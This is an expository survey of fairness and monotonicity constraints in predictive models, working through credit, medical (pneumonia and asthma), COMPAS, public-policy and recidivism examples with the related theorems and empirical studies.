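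Some of the 41 constraints may be wrong. A monotone model must follow the required direction when every other feature is held fixed, and the Polish features are financial ratios that overlap heavily. Koklev required risk to fall as the ratio of gross profit to assets rises, and also as the ratio of gross profit plus interest to assets rises. Each requirement sounds sensible alone, but if two companies have equal assets and equal gross profit, the second ratio is higher only for the one that pays more interest. That company probably has more debt, so its risk should be higher, but the constraint prevents the model from predicting a higher risk.

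The results with reversed constraints support this explanation. On Give Me Some Credit, reversing the directions made the loss of AUC about 100 times as large, so the original directions clearly fit the data better than their opposites. On the Polish data, the loss was 1.6 times as large, so the original directions fit only a little better.

However, reversing all the constraints together can't confirm that each one is right. If most of the directions are right and only a few weak features have the wrong one, reversing everything will still greatly reduce accuracy. In the Taiwanese data, for example, Koklev also constrained marital status, so that single people could never get a lower predicted risk than otherwise identical married people. We can't tell from the test whether that constraint is right.

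### Small samples and older algorithms

A true constraint can improve accuracy because small samples sometimes put risks in the wrong order by chance. Suppose two groups of borrowers have true risks of 10% and 15%. With 100 borrowers from each group, the first group will show more defaults than the second in about one sample in eight. With 10,000 from each, this almost never happens.

If the true risk function is monotone, averaging the two observed rates when they come out in the wrong order can't increase the estimate's squared distance from the truth. Averaging them replaces the estimate with the nearest monotone function. The average of two monotone functions is monotone, so the monotone functions form a convex set, and moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any point in the set. Koklev cites experiments by Altendorf and colleagues in which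 monotonicity constraints made a different type of model more accurate when data were sparse.

Boosting libraries instead build the constraint into each tree during training, so they don't have the same guarantee. Earlier algorithms could do much worse. *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy* (Ben-David, Sterling and Tran, 2009) compared eight classifiers on fifteen real datasets. Those that guaranteed monotone predictions had no meaningful statistical advantage over a classifier based on the majority label.

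That result seems to conflict with Koklev's, but the algorithms were different. If a constrained method does no better than a majority rule, either the data are far from monotone or the method is poor, and comparing finished classifiers can't show which. Ben-David (1995), in *Monotonicity Maintenance in Information-Theoretic Machine Learning Algorithms*, had earlier tried a milder approach, choosing a tree's questions based on monotonicity as well as error. This made the trees much closer to monotone without reducing their accuracy, but it did not guarantee monotonicity.

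### Pneumonia and asthma

The constraints so far are meant to match the true pattern in the data. A medical case shows why an analyst might need a constraint that contradicts that pattern.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

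The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, where their risk would have been much higher.

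The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77 and the networks' was 0.86. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

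Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, with curves for single features and a few pairs of features, to records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86% had died. Its AUC was 0.857, higher than those of boosted trees (0.849), random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care.

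A monotonicity constraint would remove the asthma effect at almost no cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have asthma, and that 8% of them die, compared with 11% of the others. If the predicted risk for patients with asthma may not be lower, the best model gives everyone a risk of 10.7%. The squared error rises by

0.1 × (0.107 − 0.08)² + 0.9 × (0.11 − 0.107)² = 0.000081

The error was already about 0.0955 because of label noise, so this is an increase of less than 0.1%.

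The constraint contradicts the recorded outcomes but barely reduces accuracy, because asthma is uncommon and the difference in risk is small. A small loss of accuracy therefore does not show that a constraint is right. The opposite constraint, that asthma may never raise the predicted risk, would not reduce accuracy at all, so an analyst who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the dangerous one.

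Monotonicity only partly solves the problem. It stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the data contain no information about how many patients with asthma would die without intensive care. If the true figure were 20%, a doctor could enter it by hand:

| Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11% | 0 |
| 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.000081 (0.08%) |
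| 20% | 11% | 0.00144 (1.5%) |

The last model is the most useful for deciding whom to admit, but it has the highest error of the three. Test data from the same hospitals would rank the models the same way, because patients with asthma received intensive care there too. To learn these patients' risk without that care, researchers would have to withhold it, which Caruana points out would be unethical.

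An analyst also has to check related features. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing features can change the curves for correlated features. If the analyst constrains only asthma and refits the model, features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease might take over part of its effect. For some features, risk should not be constrained to be monotone. In the pneumonia data, risk was high for both very low and very high heart rates.

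In the same model, predicted risk also dropped for patients over 100 years old. Caruana and colleagues thought this was probably an accident of the sample, because very few patients were that old. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) corrects the drop by enforcing monotonicity, which should make the model more accurate for new patients if risk in fact keeps rising or levels off with age. Correcting the asthma effect makes the model slightly less accurate for patients receiving the usual care. Caruana therefore considers the original model suitable for a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen under existing treatment, but not for a doctor deciding how to treat a patient.

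## When equal outcomes across groups must cost accuracy

Requiring equal selection rates can change far more of a model's predictions than the correction for asthma did. Rudin and colleagues suggest that users who can list all the equally good models can search the list for one that meets their fairness criteria. This works only if the list contains such a model, and when groups have different base rates, we can sometimes prove that it doesn't.

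### A lower bound from base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on errors that holds for every classifier, however an analyst found it. Suppose a group has base rate p and the classifier selects a share s of it. Each false positive pushes s up by one person and each false negative pushes it down by one, so s and p can differ by no more than the group's error rate e. For two groups, this gives

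|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − s₀| + |s₀ − s₁| + |s₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + |s₀ − s₁| + e₁

and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − |s₀ − s₁|

The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the gap in selection rates. Under exact parity the gap in selection rates is zero, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap in base rates or more.

We can check this on the sixteen classifiers, where b marks the group:

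| Outcome | Lowest sum of error rates the bound allows under parity | Sum for the best classifier with parity | Accuracy lost to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noisy labels | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2 points |
| Equal to b | 1 | 1 | 50 points |

With the noisy labels, the best classifier with parity is "a". Among the 50 cases with b = 0, it makes 13 false positives and 5 false negatives. The 5 false negatives cancel 5 of the false positives, so the selection rate is only 16 points above the base rate, although the error rate is 36%. The same happens in reverse where b = 1. When the outcome equals b, all the errors in a group are of the same kind, so none cancel and the bound is exact.

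Parity can reduce accuracy even when the bound is this loose. The unconstrained classifier "b" has error rates that sum to 0.68, already well above 0.32, so we cannot use the bound to work out how much accuracy is lost. The loss comes from the 50 cases on which "a" and "b" disagree, whose probabilities of a positive outcome are 0.48 or 0.52. Each changed prediction adds 0.04 errors on average, so together they add two errors per hundred cases. If the probabilities had been 0.3 and 0.7, each change would have added 0.4 errors and parity would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. The loss depends on how many people in each group are close to a toss-up, which cannot be determined from base rates alone.

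The bound also doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If base rates differ by 32 points and one group is a tenth of the population, a classifier with parity could in principle have an overall error of only 3.2%, but all the errors would then be in the smaller group, whose error rate would be 32%.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out exactly which combinations of accuracy and selection gap are mathematically possible for given group sizes and base rates. They find that classifiers with a smaller gap exist in most reasonable settings. A company therefore can't usually justify its model's gap by base rates alone. However, its features may be too weak to produce the better classifier.

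### Perfect prediction and equal opportunity

Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, would repay a loan. A lender with a perfect predictor would approve exactly those people, so its approval rates for the two groups would differ by 20 percentage points. To approve half of each group, the lender would have to refuse 10 of every 100 people in the first group even though they would repay, and approve 10 of every 100 in the second even though they would default. Accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points, and no other common approval rate would reduce that loss.

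The perfect predictor still satisfies equal opportunity, because it approves everyone in both groups who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* gives this as a reason to prefer equal opportunity to parity, and adds that parity would let a lender approve qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the approval rates matched. But Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, note that even perfect prediction does not correct the past inequities that produced the different base rates.

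Real predictors make errors, and requiring equal opportunity can then reduce accuracy. In the sixteen-classifier example it lowered accuracy by 16 points, because only the two constant classifiers satisfied it exactly. If the classifier may randomise, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* allows, the loss falls to 1.7 points. The classifier accepts everyone with a = 1 and a random quarter or so of the cases with a = 0 and b = 1, which selects 71% of the true positives in each group and makes about 35.7 errors. However, two people with identical features can now get different answers, which the person who is refused may consider unfair. Randomising does not reduce the accuracy lost by requiring parity in this example.

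A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity, but a learning method may not find one. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that no method learning from a finite sample can reliably keep disparities between subgroups low, even when an error-free rule exists.

### Fairness criteria that conflict with each other

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that people it rated high risk went on to reoffend at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these findings are connected. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR for the share of reoffenders the classifier misses. The share of non-reoffenders it flags, the false positive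 rate, is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, except in degenerate cases such as a classifier that never raises a false alarm. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The table applies the formula to those base rates, with invented values for the rest:

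| What the classifier equalises | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 51% | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| | 39% | 60% | 35% | 28% |
| FNR and FPR | 51% | 66% | 35% | 35% |
| | 39% | 54% | 35% | 35% |
| All three, to within six points | 51% | 63% | 38% | 38% |
| | 39% | 57% | 32% | 33% |

If the groups are equally large, overall accuracy is about 65% in all three cases. So the conflict is between different ideas of fairness, and choosing one over another need not change accuracy.

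Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. They also ask that people with positive outcomes have the same average score y in both groups, and people with negative outcomes the same average score x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

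p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). For example, if the base rates are 50% and 20% and positives average 0.7 in both groups, negatives must average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second.

The last rows of the table suggest a reply, which Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, develop. Practitioners rarely need exact equality, and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points. Bell and colleagues first consider false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d, the share of all combinations of the two error rates that remains possible is

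4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

for γ up to d/2. With the 12-point gap in the Florida data, a margin of two points leaves 56% of the combinations and a margin of five leaves 97%. For PPV in place of accuracy they found no such formula, but counting solutions by computer also gave many when base rates differed by less than 20 points and the margin was five.

This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Their theorem matters most when the margin is small, and a margin of five points is not small next to a gap of twelve. A different weakness of the formula from Bell and colleagues is that it counts combinations of error rates rather than models. Many of those combinations belong to useless classifiers, and the features may not let any model achieve the others.

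Their experiments on five real datasets have a similar limitation, because the program that selected people could see the true outcomes. For each pairing of outcome and grouping, it looked for a set of people that met all three criteria (with PPV) without lowering a PPV capped at 70%. Of the 16 pairings in their main results, eight had such a set at every size they tried, six only at some sizes, and two at none. One of the two failures was a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The eight successes show that base rates don't rule out a fair selection, but leave open whether a model could make that selection from the features.

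### The fairness–accuracy frontier

Liang and colleagues ask how the available features shape the trade-off. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups' error rates, not their selection rates. This choice matters in the sixteen-classifier example, where "b" errs on 34% of each group, so requiring equal error rates doesn't reduce accuracy, while requiring parity reduces it by two points.

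Each classifier has a pair of error rates, one for the red group and one for the blue. A pair is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if no other achievable pair lowers either error rate, or the gap between them, without raising another of these three quantities. People who weigh accuracy against fairness differently will prefer different points on the frontier, but none has a reason to choose a point off it.

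The shape of the frontier depends on how two rules perform, the best rule for the red group and the best rule for the blue group. The features are group-balanced if each rule gives its own group the lower error rate, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error rate under both. Balance can arise when a feature means different things in different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might signal new opportunities for high-income borrowers and evictions for low-income ones. Skew can arise when the features carry more information about one group.

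Liang and colleagues prove that with group-balanced features, moving along the frontier always lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap is then never justified, because some other rule gives both groups lower errors and a smaller gap. With group-skewed features, the frontier can include a stretch where narrowing the gap requires raising both groups' errors.

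In their example of skew, a yes/no score is right for 75% of the red group and 67% of the blue, and following it is the best rule for both. We can work out what equal error rates would cost:

| Rule | Red errors | Blue errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 25% | 33% |
| Equal errors, group unknown | 50% | 50% |
| Equal errors, group known | 33% | 33% |

If the rule can't use group membership, it can equalize errors only by ignoring the score, which makes it no more accurate than a coin toss. If it can use group membership, it only has to add random errors for the red group. When the groups are equally large, overall accuracy falls by 21 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when the features reveal the group, every point on the frontier gives the worse-off group its lowest achievable error. Banning the use of group membership can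 therefore greatly increase the accuracy lost by making a rule fair.

Neither kind of equality in this example helps the blue group. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that, in general, if nobody can improve accuracy for the worse-off group, equal errors require worse predictions for the other group. It also cites studies in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. The frontier describes what is possible with a fixed set of features, and better features can move it.

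Analysts have to estimate the frontier from a sample, so an apparent improvement may be due to chance. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) gives a statistical test of whether some permitted algorithm would beat the current one in both fairness and accuracy, and *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) shows how to test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

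### When the recorded labels are biased

All the losses in accuracy described so far assume that the labels are right. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study data that misrepresent a disadvantaged group because some of its positive cases are missing or mislabeled as negative. They prove that requiring equal opportunity can then produce a more accurate model.

Suppose the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population. In each group, the best classifier selects half the people; 80% of those it selects are positives, and 80% of those it rejects are negatives. Suppose also that biased assessors record half of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives. Among the members of that group whom the best classifier selects, the share recorded as positive falls from 80% to 40%, so a method that treats the records as correct will reject the whole group.

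Equal opportunity prevents this, because a classifier that rejected every positive in the smaller group would also have to reject every positive in the larger one. The assessors were equally likely to mislabel any positive case, so the best classifier still selects 80% of the recorded positives in each group and satisfies the constraint on the biased records.

| Model | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
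|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records, no constraint | 21.25% | 27.5% |
| Most accurate on the records with equal opportunity | 23.75% | 20% |

An analyst who has only the records would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, when it actually raises accuracy by 7.5. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population, that classifier errs on fewer than a third of cases, and the bias does not remove every positive.

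Other constraints are less reliable. Consider a perfect classifier that selects half of each group. If half the disadvantaged group's positives are missing from the training data, the classifier will select only a third of that group's remaining members, which violates demographic parity on that data. Equalized odds fails when assessors mislabel positives as negatives, because correct selections then look like false positives.

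The theorem assumes unlimited data and two groups with the same true base rate and the same rate of noise. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to any distribution and hypothesis class, provided that the best classifier is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. The essential assumption is that the best classifier is fair. The constraint then doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy on the true labels, so it can exclude misleading models without excluding the right one. If the groups differ in a way that makes the best classifier unfair, the constraint excludes that classifier too.

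*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reports that some researchers attribute the trade-off to real differences in qualifications and others to biased labels. It adds that a trade-off measured on fixed data may not persist once people start using the model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that criminal justice models adjusted for parity appear less accurate, especially for Black and Hispanic people, but argues that such figures overstate the loss of accuracy.

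The records alone can't show whether assessors were biased or the groups' qualifications really differ, because both can produce the same data, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Blum and Stangl, for example, cite research on offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. If a model is trained on such arrests, a measured loss of accuracy under a fairness constraint is weak evidence against the constraint.

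### Whether simplicity creates inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that sparsity and fairness conflict. In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits those at the top. An applicant's true merit depends on their features, not their group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high merit. A simple scoring rule, such as a short decision tree, gives the same average score to all applicants who share the values of certain features and ignores their other features.

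Suppose merit is 1 for applicants with strong admission essays and 0 for the others, and a college ignores the essays. Of the 100 applicants from each group, 60 in the advantaged group and 20 in the disadvantaged group have strong essays, so everyone gets a score of 0.4. If the college admits 20 people by lottery, their average merit will be about 0.4 and about half will come from the disadvantaged group. If it instead uses the essays to admit the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong ones, average merit rises to 1 and all 20 come from that group.

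Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple score has an alternative of this kind. At every admission rate, the alternative does at least as well on both average merit and the share of disadvantaged applicants admitted, and at some rate it does strictly better on both. They also prove that simplification gives the institution a reason to discriminate. Once the college ignores essays, advantaged applicants have an average merit of 0.6 and disadvantaged applicants 0.2. A college that cares only about merit would now prefer the advantaged group, although group membership added no information when the college read the essays.

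They compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. After the laws took effect, the racial gap in callbacks grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record relied more on race.

But a complex model isn't always fairer than a simple one. If the college read the essays and admitted all 80 applicants with strong ones, only a quarter of those admitted would be disadvantaged, compared with about half under a lottery. The alternative that improves on both counts may have to treat members of the two groups differently even if they are otherwise the same, which the law sometimes forbids. The theorem also assumes that the institution knows everyone's true merit, and it guarantees no minimum improvement. A seven-leaf credit tree could satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be so close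 to the better model that no available dataset would reveal the difference.

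## Evidence on fairer models of equal accuracy

On many datasets, a model can be fairer than the one in use and just as accurate, although differing base rates can force a fair model to be less accurate. Researchers looking for such models in criminal justice, lending, health care and public services often found large differences in fairness between models of similar accuracy. The largest gains usually came from using group membership in the decision, which the law may not allow.

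### How much fairness varies among good models

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, asked how large or small the gap between two groups can be among models about as accurate as one already in use. They used ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with COMPAS as the existing model. The alternatives were logistic regressions on age, number of prior offences, and the squares and product of the two. An alternative qualified if its training loss was at most 1% higher than COMPAS's.

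Nobody can list all of these models, so the method searches for the extremes. To find the smallest value of the gap, it minimises

gap(f) + λ × (loss(f) − highest loss allowed)

Here λ is a penalty for exceeding the limit. The algorithm raises λ when the loss is too high, lowers it when there is room to spare, and refits the model each time. It ends with a random mixture of models, which a final step reduces to at most two. Reversing the sign of the gap gives the other extreme. (Langlade and colleagues later computed provable ranges of this kind for sparse models.)

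The table gives the results on the half of the data held back for testing. Each gap is the average risk score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, where scores run from 0 to 1.

| Defendants compared | Lowest gap among good models | Highest gap among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

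In every row, COMPAS has a larger gap than any of the good models, so accuracy can't justify its disparities. In the row for all defendants, equal average scores are feasible. If a court used the lowest-gap model for a random two-thirds of defendants and the highest-gap model for the rest, the expected gap would be zero. In the other two rows, even the lowest gap is above zero, so no model in this class removes the gap at this tolerance.

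The tolerance in this study is measured from the loss of COMPAS rather than that of the best possible model. If an existing model is poor, many others perform as well, so it is easier to find a fair one among them.

The extremes also don't show how fair a good model is likely to be if nobody looks for a fair one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* measured this on three datasets. It used the largest possible Rashomon set, which contains every way of answering "yes" or "no" for the people in a dataset, as long as the expected loss is within the tolerance. The paper calculated expected loss from each person's probability of a positive outcome, estimated with logistic regression. Boosted trees gave similar results.

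| Dataset | Records | Accuracy lost when parity gap reaches zero | Predictions that differ from the best model's in a random good model, tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.4 points | 12% |
| Adult | 46,443 | just over 2 points | 7% |
| Health | 184,308 | under 0.5 points | 5% |

Enforcing statistical parity reduced accuracy very little on two of the datasets. But models drawn at random had much larger parity gaps than the fairest model at the same tolerance. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would reduce the gap by about 46%. On Health, drawing models at random from the full set reduced the gap only slightly, although random linear models did better.

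A random draw from the full set is also a poor choice for accuracy. On German Credit, raising the tolerance from half a point to two points increases the number of models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. Almost all the models are therefore close to the two-point limit, and a random one loses nearly two points of accuracy. Ordinary training loses less. The random linear models used on average about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit, 15% on Adult and 2% on Health.

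These figures depend on the estimated probabilities. If people's true probabilities are further from ½ than the estimates, changing their predictions reduces accuracy by more than the table shows.

### Separate cutoffs for each group

The fairest model in that study has a simple form. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 200 men and 40% of 100 women. Approving one more woman narrows the gap by one percentage point, while refusing one more man narrows it by half a point. As before, changing a prediction adds |2η − 1| expected errors, where η is the person's probability of repaying. If the next woman in line has η = 0.45, approving her adds 0.1 expected errors per point of the gap. If the next man has η = 0.53, refusing him adds 0.06 expected errors, or 0.12 per point, so the lender should approve the woman first.

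The best solution for parity always changes the predictions closest to ½ within each group. This is the same as giving each group its own cutoff, so an analyst can apply the rule to new people without knowing their outcomes.

The rule tends to change more predictions in the smaller group, where each change has a larger effect on the group's rate. On German Credit, where the gap disappears, predictions differ from the most accurate model's for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. In random models with the same tolerance, the figures are 6.2% and 5.1%.

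Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested separate cutoffs on four models, three of which they built with government agencies and the fourth from public data. Each model ranks people, buildings or projects by need, and a programme that can help only a limited number of people helps those at the top of the list. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who really had the need, and fairness by recall, the share of those in need that the programme selected. Equal recall is the same as equal opportunity.

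| Programme | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people likely to return to jail, Kansas | White and non-white people | 0.84 |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | Higher- and lower-income areas | 0.47 |
| Support for students likely to drop out, El Salvador | Students of normal age for their grade and older ones | 0.71 |
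| Help for school funding requests likely to fail, United States | Poorer schools and others | 0.83 |

Before Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people, and the disparity for students in El Salvador was as large as 250%. They chose cutoffs that equalised recall in one period and applied them in a later one. Recall became much more equal, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. The small size of these changes is better evidence than a high p-value, which does not prove that there was no loss, especially in El Salvador, where they had few periods to compare.

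In an initial test in Kansas, every trained model had a significant disparity before its cutoffs were changed, so choosing among the models would not have been enough. Changing the cutoffs removed most of the disparity and lowered precision by 0.06 percentage points on average.

An invented example shows why the loss can be so small. Suppose 1,000 white people and 500 Black people in a county will return to jail, and the county's 500 outreach places reach 180 of the white people (18%) and 60 of the Black people (12%). The county then moves 50 places from white people with an average risk of 40% to Black people with an average risk of 38%. Among those who will return to jail, it reaches 20 fewer white people and 19 more Black people, so recall becomes 16% for white people and 15.8% for Black people. Precision falls from 48% to 47.8%, because the people who lose places and the people who gain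 them have almost the same risk.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss would be larger under two conditions. If a programme has many places, few people near the cutoff may be in need, so the cutoffs would have to move further to equalise recall. If the features predict need poorly for one group, the programme would have to select more people who are not in need to reach the same share of those in that group who are.

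The researchers also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This worked less well for Hispanic people in Kansas, who made up 11% of each cohort. They suspected that the model chosen for such a small group looked more precise than it was, so the programme set aside too few places. When they increased the group's share above 20% by resampling, the method became competitive.

### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

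Lenders also struggle to measure fairness because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of all applications but received only 19.7% of the funded loans, so the funded loans are not a representative sample of the applications.

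The method fits a default model to the funded loans and uses it to estimate default probabilities for the applicants who weren't funded. It then searches for a model with a smaller gap between groups in average predicted risk, measured across all applicants. A variant also replaces the known outcomes with estimates, which reduces the label noise.

The method works if funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded features have the same risk, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. Suppose loan officers also relied on interviews that aren't recorded in the data. Among applicants with the same recorded features, those funded might default 4% of the time, while those refused would have defaulted 12% of the time, but the method would assign 4% to both groups.

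Because the true outcomes are missing, Coston and colleagues tested the method on funding decisions and defaults simulated from the real applications. The resulting models had smaller gaps between disadvantaged and other regions than the standard models did, with a similar AUC. Evaluating the models only on funded applicants made the gaps look smaller than they were across all applicants, and made some models look more accurate than they were.

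The simulation supports the method only under favourable conditions. Funding depended only on the recorded features, so the main assumption was true by construction. A real lender can't confirm that assumption from its own records.

### Averaging over many models

Some of the differences in fairness between models come from chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models of the same kind on random resamples of the same training data, then compared their predictions for each person in a test set. They call the probability that two of the models agree about a person self-consistency. If B₀ of the B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", it is

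1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency ranges from just under 0.5, for a vote of 51 to 50, to 1, for a vote of 101 to 0. For random forests on the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary.

Cooper and colleagues then used the models' majority vote as the prediction, but made no prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, a prediction requires at least 87 to agree. In a second version, each vote was the majority vote of many models, which made the votes more consistent and left fewer people without a prediction.

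They report that most standard fairness benchmarks have nearly equal error rates across groups once an analyst accounts for this variation, without any method designed to make models fair. Their examples give a more mixed picture of what voting itself contributes:

| Data and error rate compared | Gap, average of single models | Gap, first version | Gap, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives, women and men | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
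| New York mortgages in 2017, false negatives, Hispanic and other applicants | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| COMPAS, false positives, white and non-white defendants | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |

Adult was the only dataset on which both versions reduced the gap, and it is one of two exceptions that Cooper and colleagues mention to their finding of near-equality. On the other datasets the gap was already small on average, but individual models had very different error rates for each group. A researcher who trains only a few models may therefore find a large gap by chance, or remove one that would not have appeared in another sample.

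Voting improves accuracy partly by leaving out the hardest cases. On Adult, single random forests misclassified 17% of people. In the first version, voting misclassified 8% of the people it made predictions for, while the error rate among the others was close to 40%. On COMPAS, this rule would leave almost half the people without a prediction from random forests. A court would still have to decide those cases, and its decisions might be less fair than the predictions the models made.

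### People whose prediction depends on the model

Even when good models treat groups alike, they may disagree about individuals. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* gives a formula for how often this happens in a large dataset. The probability that a random model from the full Rashomon set reverses the best model's prediction for a person is

1 / (1 + exp(C × |2η − 1|))

where C depends on the data and falls as the tolerance rises. If C is 6, the probability is 50% for an exact toss-up, 23% for someone with η = 0.6 and 0.8% for someone with η = 0.9. At a higher tolerance, changes also reach people whose outcomes are more certain.

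Models that an institution might realistically use can agree more often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The researchers built 78 scoring systems with a tolerance of one percentage point and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen systems agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

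This is far more agreement than equal accuracy guarantees. If 78 models each err on 35% of cases, and their errors overlap as little as possible, two models picked at random disagree on about 46% of cases. In Catalonia, the disagreements were mostly about people close to the cutoff. The systems often agreed even though their weights differed widely. The researchers suggest that monotonicity and fairness requirements may have contributed to this agreement by excluding more unusual models.

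Still, for roughly 560 people, the prediction depended on which system the prison happened to choose. The researchers propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average scoring system fitted without a search for fairness, this changed the errors as follows:

| Measure | Average scoring system | Lowest score from 78 systems |
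|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders classed as reoffenders | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |

Accuracy rises mainly because 71% of the people released did not reoffend, so reducing false alarms raises accuracy more than missing some reoffenders lowers it. If we give reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight, accuracy improves only from 70.0% to 70.6%. The policy mostly exchanges false alarms for missed reoffenders. Prisons may prefer this exchange, but someone has to judge how serious the additional missed reoffenders are.

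### Why good models may not spread scarce places more fairly

If good models disagree about people near the cutoff, a hospital with too few places might use those models to reach different patients. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Allocation Multiplicity* and found that most of the expected benefits did not appear.

They start by counting the equally useful ways to assign the places. Suppose six of ten applicants qualify for five places, and a model selects four who qualify and one who doesn't. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six and four ways to choose one of the others, so 60 selections are equally useful. For 1,000 patients the number is enormous, but the good models may produce only a few of these selections.

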